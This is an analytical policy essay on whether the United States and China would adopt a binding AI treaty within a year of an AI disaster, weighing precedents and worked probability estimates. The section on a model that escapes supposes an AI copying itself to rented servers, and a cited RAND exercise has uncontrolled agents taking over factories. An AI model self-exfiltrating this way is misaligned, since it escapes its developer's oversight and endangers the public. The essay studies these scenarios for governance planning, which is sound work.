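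The two governments' public positions on standards are far apart. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China is publicly more willing, but its offer is also easier to make, because rules would constrain the leader most and the United States leads. Whether China would admit inspectors is a much better test of its willingness, and Wang did not say that it would.

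A treaty limiting development would require both governments to give up the most, in military as well as economic advantage. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao writes that verification problems and a lack of trust already hold back talks on AI and nuclear weapons. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts, and leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

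A rough calculation shows why a disaster might not be enough to produce such limits. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at *B*, and would lose *L* if it kept to a limit while its rival secretly cheated. If the probability of secret cheating is *p*, the government gains on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If falling behind would be nine times as bad as mutual restraint would be good, a government should agree to restraint only if it puts the chance of its rival cheating below 10%. A disaster that tripled the value of restraint would raise that threshold to 25%, but it would not help anybody find a hidden training run. With a duty to warn, a government loses little if its rival stays silent. If that loss is a quarter of the benefit of mutual warning, joining makes sense even when the chance of silence is nearly 80%.

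These numbers are invented, and a real government would also consider cheating. Still, the calculation separates governments' desire for restraint from their ability to verify it, which forecasts of a treaty often treat as one. A disaster can increase the desire, but verification depends on technical work and access to data centres, and neither is likely to appear in the months after a disaster unless somebody has already prepared it.

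### How the United States could join

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present approve it. With all 100 present, that means 67 votes, more than either party has held since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the Limited Test-Ban Treaty in September 1963, seven weeks after its signing, but in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The modest Chernobyl treaties took almost two years to go from adoption to American ratification.

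The president can also make an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does but does not need the two-thirds vote. Congress approves some of these agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses. Others rest on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing laws. Barack Obama's administration joined the Minamata treaty on mercury this way in 2013.

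A notification agreement would suit this route well. A close precedent is the agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, which took effect the same day. It obliged each to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. There had been no recent disaster, and the two governments trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. They signed because either might mistake the other's accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, writing in the Tsinghua collection, fears that failures of autonomous AI could lead to the same mistake.

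In an executive agreement, a president can promise that the government will pass on what it knows, but probably cannot order every AI company to report incidents unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. The next president can also abandon the agreement. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump has withdrawn from it twice. Anything as intrusive as a cap on training would need more support than one president can give.

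The twelve-month test does not require ratification. But American negotiators know that the Senate may have to approve what they write, which gives them another reason to ask for little. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision, so Xi's view matters far more than the committee's vote.

### The case that a disaster would bring them together

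In the optimistic forecast, a disaster convinces both governments that they face the same danger, and AI companies help them agree because each wants its competitors bound by the same rules. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought regulation for years before coming out in favour of international limits in September 1986. The ozone hole had made the science harder to dismiss, and American producers expected their own government to restrict CFCs soon. They had already lost most of their aerosol business to a ban in 1978 while European rivals carried on, so DuPont wanted any new rules to apply to everybody. It also knew of chemicals that could replace CFCs, but they cost more,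 and customers had little reason to buy them unless the law restricted CFCs.

DuPont's support made it easier for the American government to press for a strong treaty, but the company did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty's adoption. Governments adopted the treaty 28 months after scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, even with a framework convention already in place to build on. China did not join until 1991, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay to comply. Even this very successful treaty would have failed the twelve-month test on both speed and membership.

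Some AI company leaders have begun to call for limits on their own industry, as DuPont did with CFCs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes American laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

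These are proposals for national law, so they would not themselves pass the test, but they could still lead towards a treaty, as American regulation did for CFCs. A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies would use up part of their lead over Chinese ones, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for China to accept the same wait. If it works this way, the companies' pressure for an international rule would grow once a national rule was in force or clearly on its way, and reaching that point after a disaster could easily take most of the twelve months.

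The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, DuPont could sell its customers another chemical, but a company that delays a frontier model has no equivalent to sell instead. Second, the leaders who backed the September call all run American companies or, in Hassabis's case, a laboratory owned by an American company. A treaty would also need the Chinese government's agreement, and it is far from clear that Chinese developers are asking their government for limits.

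David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic can afford outside testers more easily than a start-up can, so the suspicion is reasonable, but a self-interested company can still support a good rule. European producers suspected DuPont of using the ozone treaty to win their customers, and the treaty worked anyway. The objection may matter more as a sign of how the White House would respond. If someone close to the president sees the companies' warnings as a bid for advantage, the companies' support won't persuade the White House as DuPont's helped to do, at least until a disaster makes the warnings look sincere.

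### The case that a disaster would drive them apart

In the pessimistic forecast, each government blames the other, classifies the evidence and tightens its own controls. Xiao Qian points out that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. They would have to judge this in the first days of a crisis, when they knew least, and a wrong public accusation is difficult to withdraw.

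American policy already shows some of this tendency to respond to harm from AI by competing harder. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Many officials in both countries would probably draw the same conclusion from a much larger attack.

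Governments can also impose national controls quickly. Three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the thaw between the two countries. In 2026 the US government also issued an order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. Such controls don't need anyone else's consent, which makes them attractive to leaders who need to be seen acting within days.

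Controls of this kind would make a demanding treaty harder to agree. If Washington considers a model too sensitive for foreigners to use, it is very unlikely to give Chinese investigators the model's logs. China would also have more reason to see a proposed cap on training as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

But they don't necessarily prevent a modest one. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments set up the incident channel while fighting over chips, partly by keeping chips out of the talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs but also produced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Rivals particularly need such arrangements because they are more likely than allies to mistake an accident for an attack. So a disaster could lead to both tighter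 controls on chips and models and a binding duty to warn in the same year, which would make both forecasts partly right.

Whether the two countries would accept an obligation would depend largely on who was hurt and who was to blame. If criminals used AI to harm both countries, each government could sign without admitting fault. If one country's model harmed only the other, the victim would want more than a promise of earlier warning next time. The country at fault might welcome a modest treaty, as the Soviet Union did in 1986, but the victim would have to be willing to settle for that.

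The relationship is also unusually personal. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the arrangement depends on that relationship, the two governments might not use the channel if a disaster happened after either man left office or after they had fallen out.

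### How fast governments move without a shock

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, illustrate the normal pace of negotiations. Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss these weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

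The US–China incident channel was announced in September, about four months after the decision in May to start talks. No disaster drove those talks or the weapons talks, which involve dozens of governments and could restrict what their armed forces may use. The channel involves only two governments and so far doesn't oblige them to do anything. If a disaster made negotiators ten times faster, the 13 years it took just to begin drafting weapons rules would shrink to almost 16 months, still longer than the test allows. A binding duty to warn would need much less speeding up, because the two governments already have the channel and would mainly have to agree on what must go through it.

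## Four AI disasters assessed

Four hypothetical disasters show how the seven conditions combine. For each one, we assess whether the United States and China would adopt a binding agreement within twelve months, and which of the three kinds of treaty it would most likely be.

### A week-long blackout

An American company sells an AI agent that balances supply and demand on power grids, and operators in several countries use it. The agent makes an error, and parts of those countries lose electricity for a week. Some people die because hospital generators run out of fuel.

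Forecasters consider this one of the more likely forms of a large AI disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

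Most of the conditions look fairly good. The harm crosses borders. Investigators would probably confirm within weeks that the agent had sent the commands, even if they argued for much longer about why it did. The United States would be the originating state, at least for sending warnings. Negotiators would have no agreed text to start from, but they could adapt the 1986 notification treaty and meet at the UN or the G20.

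No treaty specifically obliges Washington to tell other governments about a faulty grid agent, either. This legal gap is less obvious than the one in 1986, because people notice a blackout even if no government reports it. A warning would mainly help countries that use the same agent and still have power, because their operators could disconnect it before it made the same mistake.

The most likely obstacle to a treaty is a lack of aligned interests between the United States and China. Their grids are not connected, so the blackout might harm only one of them, or neither. If it hit France, Germany and Poland, the European Union could tighten its own rules without the agreement of either country.

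A real blackout shows that such an event may need little diplomacy. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, partly because a software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. A joint American and Canadian task force published its findings on the causes about three months later. Although the harm had crossed a border and the two friendly governments agreed on what had happened, the main legal result was a 2005 American statute that made reliability standards compulsory. A treaty would have added little because the two countries' grid operators already worked together.

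The first week after an AI blackout would be the most dangerous, because nobody would know yet that an error had caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The research organisation RAND ran the exercises. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world, and the players had to recommend a response before they knew who was behind it.

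If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted China to join a broad coalition against them. If an AI agent was acting by itself, the players wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, so a government that guessed wrong could lose the partner it needed for a treaty.

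### The blackout in numbers

A forecast for the blackout becomes easier to examine when it is split into three steps. The probabilities below are assumptions for illustration:

- The states concerned accept within three months that the AI agent caused the blackout: 0.7.
- If they do, a forum and a draft text are available: 0.5.
- If both of those steps succeed, the United States and China accept a duty to notify: 0.4.

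All three steps have to succeed, so the chance of a notification treaty within a year is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, or about one in seven.

If somebody has already prepared a suitable text, the second probability might be 0.9, which would raise the result to about 0.25. A treaty limiting AI development would be much less likely. Negotiators are less likely to have a usable text (say 0.3), and the two powers are very unlikely to accept it (say 0.05). That gives 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.01.

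Acceptance by the two powers could raise the chance of a treaty the most. If it were certain, the chance of a notification treaty would rise from 0.14 to 0.35. Certainty about the forum and text would raise it only to 0.28, and certainty about the cause to 0.20. The difference is proportionally much larger for a treaty limiting development. Certainty about the cause would raise the chance from 0.01 to about 0.015, and a 0.9 chance of a forum and text would raise it to about 0.03. If the two powers were as willing to accept limits as they are to accept notification, the chance would be 0.08. But it is hard to make them more willing before a disaster, while people can start drafting a text at any time.

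Each later probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose the probability that the two powers would accept a duty to notify is 0.4 if everyone agrees on the cause, but 0.05 if they are still blaming each other. The average across both situations is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.3. A forecaster who used this average in the third step would count the risk of a disputed cause twice and get a final answer of about 0.10 instead of 0.14.

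The same rule suggests that 0.25 is too optimistic for a prepared text. Governments are more likely to have a text ready when they already want a treaty, so the original 0.4 describes two fairly willing governments. A text written by outside researchers would also exist when the governments have little interest in it. Suppose the researchers make a text available in an extra 40 cases out of 100, and the two powers accept it in only a tenth of those. The result is 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.17, so the text adds three percentage points rather than eleven. A text that American and Chinese officials had helped write would probably add more, because their participation would itself be a sign of willingness.

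The calculation also ignores the possibility that governments sign a treaty while still arguing about the cause, which makes the result slightly too low. It assumes that the blackout affects both powers enough to get their attention, so 0.4 would be too high for a purely European blackout.

### An epidemic caused with help from an open-weight model

A small extremist group uses an open-weight model to help it cause an epidemic. The disease kills people in dozens of countries, including the United States and China.

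The two countries' interests are closer here than after the blackout. Both are victims, neither government is to blame for the attack itself, and each wants to stop another group from trying the same thing. The law also has a clear gap, because no treaty requires governments to check what a model can do before a company publishes its weights. The institutions are weaker than they look. The United States has left the World Health Organization, so the obvious forum lacks one of the two essential members. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it has no inspectors and a very small staff.

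Attribution is the condition most likely to block a treaty on AI. Scientists would have to show that the epidemic was deliberate, the police would have to find the group, and somebody would have to show that the model had made a real difference. The only record of what the group asked the model might be on the group's computers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist and did not name its final suspect until 2008. Without an accepted finding about the model, governments would have good reasons to tighten rules on laboratories and health, but much less reason to negotiate about AI.

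Naming the model could also turn the two victims against each other. If a Chinese company had published it, American politicians would blame Beijing for allowing the release, and China would likewise blame Washington if the model were American. The company might reply that somebody else had modified the model after its release. Governments would therefore dispute which state the disaster originated in, even if everyone agreed on who had spread the disease.

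*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 about a similar disaster. The 14 participants were senior figures from government, industry and research, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. In the scenario, extremists used AI tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. Investigators identified the group within about four weeks of the opening scene, but an international commission of inquiry formed only a year later, in the final scene, so it would have missed the twelve-month deadline.

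The participants played the members of that commission. None of them wanted to wait and see, but they had "a limited appetite for creating entirely new regimes". They preferred to improve existing arrangements and set up a forum where countries could discuss the risks, agree on red lines and develop good practice. They disagreed sharply about international punishments, because some doubted that states could ever agree on how to enforce them. This is fairly weak evidence of what leaders would do, because the participants were not negotiating for their governments and an imaginary epidemic doesn't frighten people as a real one would. Still, their reluctance is some evidence, since they could have asked for a new treaty without any consequences for themselves.

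The anthrax letters are a more worrying precedent. Governments had been negotiating since 1995 on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and by 2001 they had a complete draft. The United States rejected it that July. The letters arrived in September and October, and in December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiations. A biological attack on American soil did not change the government's position, even though a forum and a complete draft already existed.

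On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Such a resolution binds all UN members immediately, without ratification, as long as none of the five permanent members vetoes it. After an AI-assisted epidemic, the United States and China, both permanent members, could perhaps within weeks use the Council to order states to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

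A Security Council resolution might be the most important legal result of the epidemic, but it would not be a treaty. The Council would use powers states gave it in the UN Charter, so no state would join a new agreement. A forecaster who wants to count such a resolution should say so before the disaster.

A notification treaty is again the most likely of the three. It could oblige governments to warn each other about models that give serious help with biological weapons. A safety-standards treaty that required models to be tested before they are published would deal more directly with the cause, but each government would have to restrict its own developers and trust the other's tests. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that the policies adopted after crises are often ones that are already prepared and seem easy. A duty to warn fits that description much better than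 a testing regime.

### A model that escapes and is caught

A company finds that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers. The company spends four days tracking down the copies and shuts off the last one before the model harms anyone outside the company.

If the company is open about what happened, several conditions for a treaty are in place. Its logs make attribution unusually clear, and nobody doubts which country the incident comes from. The incident also exposes a gap in reporting rules, many of which don't cover near misses. The United States and China could discuss it through their new channel for AI incidents, and a notification treaty adapted from the 1986 text would suit the problem well.

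The missing condition is harm across borders. Like Three Mile Island, the escape would alarm people in the country where it happened but give other governments little to demand. Those governments might not even hear about it, because the company could tell only its own government, which might keep the details secret, as the American government did with the encryption flaws.

Fear can sometimes lead to a treaty without a disaster, as it did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Warning shots*, an online essay, argues that people do care about AI risk but aren't paying attention or don't understand it. Less harmful events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could therefore change opinion and might eventually be enough to bring about a treaty. The essay also objects to comparing AI with earlier disasters, because a single AI incident could kill everyone. Reactor accidents never threatened human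 extinction, so leaders who believed that a four-day escape had nearly caused it would have a new reason to sign a demanding treaty.

But leaders would have to believe it, and the successful containment would make that harder. The company would say that its safeguards had worked, while critics would say that it had been lucky. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns of extinction but is not optimistic about the response to a disaster. It calls the idea that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses "a fantasy", and says that even a fairly unambiguous warning might lead to a minimal response or one that backfires.

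The RAND exercises suggest another difficulty. In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Cooperation with China was attractive because the agents were still loose and neither country could stop them alone. In the four-day escape, the company shuts off the last copy, probably before the diplomats have met, which removes that reason to cooperate. A notification treaty is still the most likely of the three, but officials would more likely use the existing channel and tighten their national rules.

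### Two years of financial losses

Banks and insurers in many countries use AI systems to decide what to charge for loans and policies. The systems all make similar small mistakes. Over two years the losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but they build up gradually and no single day stands out.

Of the four disasters, this is the one existing institutions are best suited to handle. American and Chinese officials already sit together on the Financial Stability Board and on the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for bank capital. The harm also crosses borders, and regulators in both countries would want to limit it.

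The difficulty of attributing the losses to AI would probably prevent a treaty anyway. Interest rates, fraud and ordinary bad judgement also cause losses, and each bank would have reasons to keep its data private. Even sudden financial events can be hard to explain. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one large automated sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to the crash. A slow loss spread over thousands of institutions would be much harder to trace, and no one country would be its source.

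As with other slow harms, the twelve months have no obvious starting date. A forecaster could count from the day the Financial Stability Board publishes a finding that AI caused the losses, but should choose that rule in advance.

The existing institutions are good enough that they might even make a treaty less likely. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Financial regulators usually agree on voluntary standards and then write them into national law, as they did with Basel III. They would see little need for a treaty, and there is no obvious gap in international law for one to fill. A duty to notify also fits this disaster badly, because there is no single event for a government to report. Voluntary standards are far more likely than a treaty, but if the losses did lead to one, it would most likely set safety standards, such as rules for testing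 the systems that price loans.

| | Week-long blackout | Epidemic | Escaped model | Financial losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partial, the UN or the G20 | Partial, since the US has left the WHO | Partial, the US–China channel | Strong, but used to voluntary standards |
| Clear attribution | Probably, for the agent's role | Doubtful, for the model's role | Yes, if the company is open | Poor |
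| Harm across borders | Yes, but perhaps not in the US or China | Yes, in both | None | Yes |
| Aligned political interests | Weak unless both powers suffer | Fairly strong, until the model's origin divides them | Weak after containment | Moderate, for voluntary standards |
| Available solutions | The 1986 text, with changes | The same for warnings, little for open-weight models | The 1986 text, with changes | Voluntary standards |
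| Identifiable originating state | Yes, the developer's | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Obvious gap in the law | Partly | Yes, on publishing dangerous models | Yes, on near misses | No |
| Condition most likely to block a treaty | Aligned interests | Attribution | Harm across borders | Attribution |
| Likeliest of the three treaties | Notification | Notification | Notification | Safety standards |
| Chance of any treaty within a year | Low, 0.14 on the assumed numbers | Low | Very low | Close to zero |

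### How these results compare with published forecasts

Several groups have published forecasts of how governments will respond to AI. None of those below directly estimates how likely the United States and China are to adopt a treaty within a year of a disaster, but some cover similar enough questions to be a useful check.

The most encouraging figure comes from a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, mostly from people who work on foreign policy, security or AI. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would push governments towards more coherent governance, and only 9% expected minimal effects.

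That is consistent with a 14% chance of a treaty, because the question was about the direction of change. A respondent who expected slightly better cooperation and one who expected a world treaty could give the same answer. On average, respondents expected governance in 2035 to reach only 32 on a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. The sample was also narrow, since 84% of those who gave a location were in North America.

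In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". This is a stronger claim than the one in the full results, because a person can believe that an accident would help without believing that it is the most likely route. When the survey asked what would most likely lead to a binding multilateral agreement, the most common answer was a deal between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal call "a dim prospect".

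The forecast most like the worked example comes from a 2023 workshop organised by Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants gave a median 30% chance that the United States would, by 2025, limit the computing power used to train AI models if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it did not.

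Tripling the chance is a large effect, but the catastrophe may not account for all of it. AI catastrophes are more likely when AI is advancing quickly, and fast progress might make governments regulate anyway. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was also lenient, since it included any disaster that led a senior leader of one of the five permanent members of the Security Council to express concern in public. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

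The participants gave a purely American limit on AI training only a 30% chance after a catastrophe. A treaty would also need China's agreement, so its chance should be much lower, although 1% may be too pessimistic.

Forecasts on Metaculus itself are higher. Forecasters on its *Forecasting AI Futures* page put the chance that the United States and China join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. On another Metaculus question, forecasters put the chance that the two countries agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. These figures are undated, so they may not reflect the two countries' talks in the autumn of 2026.

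The 9% is much higher than the 0.01 in the worked example, but it does not depend on a disaster and allows more time. The question also says "agreement", which could include a political promise. If the first two steps of the three-step calculation stay at 0.7 and 0.3, the chance that both powers accept would have to be 0.43 to produce 9%. The powers would then be slightly more willing to limit AI development than the example assumes they are to send each other warnings. That is hard to believe, so the forecasters probably have in mind weaker agreements or routes that don't begin with a disaster.

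The low chance of a disaster soon also makes an early treaty less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 62% chance of a major AI event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 16% chance of an event by 2031, though medians do not combine exactly. If every such event had the blackout's 14% chance of producing a treaty, the chance of a disaster by 2031 and a treaty within the following year would be about 2%. Anyone who puts the chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 at 16% must expect disasters to come sooner, expect a stronger response to them, or think a treaty would most likely come without a disaster.

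Metaculus forecasters are also pessimistic about the response to a very large disaster. They give a 78% chance that the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. However, few people answered, and what counts as sufficient is partly a matter of opinion.

### Common forecasting errors

The size of the harm is a poor guide to how likely a treaty is. Bhopal killed thousands of people and the Cuban Missile Crisis very few, yet only the missile crisis led to a treaty within a year. More deaths put more pressure on governments, but that pressure may lead to national bans, lawsuits or military threats instead of a treaty. In the examples above, the epidemic might kill many times more people than the blackout without being much more likely to produce a treaty on AI.

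Another error is to count every official response as a treaty. Metaculus forecasters give a 35% chance that a new international organisation focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 members, will be set up before 2029. Such an organisation would not need a treaty or China's membership. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but a government can do that alone. If the G20 issued a declaration after the blackout, many newspapers would probably call it a historic agreement even if it were not binding.

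People also remember Chernobyl and forget the disasters that led to no quick treaty. Chernobyl and the Cuban Missile Crisis each led to a treaty within a year. No treaty followed within a year of the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, the Sandoz fire, the anthrax letters, the 2003 blackout, Fukushima, WannaCry, COVID-19 or the CrowdStrike outage. People often cite the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 as a disaster that changed international law, but governments did not adopt a treaty on safety at sea until January 1914, 21 months later.

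That makes two successes out of thirteen, or about 15%, which is close to the 0.14 in the worked example only by coincidence. The list is not a fair sample, since it contains only famous events and mixes very different kinds of harm. Including less famous accidents would almost certainly lower the figure. It is still a better starting point than Chernobyl alone. A forecaster can adjust it upwards if the disaster hurt both the United States and China and nobody disputes the cause, and sharply downwards if the proposed treaty would limit what American or Chinese companies can build.
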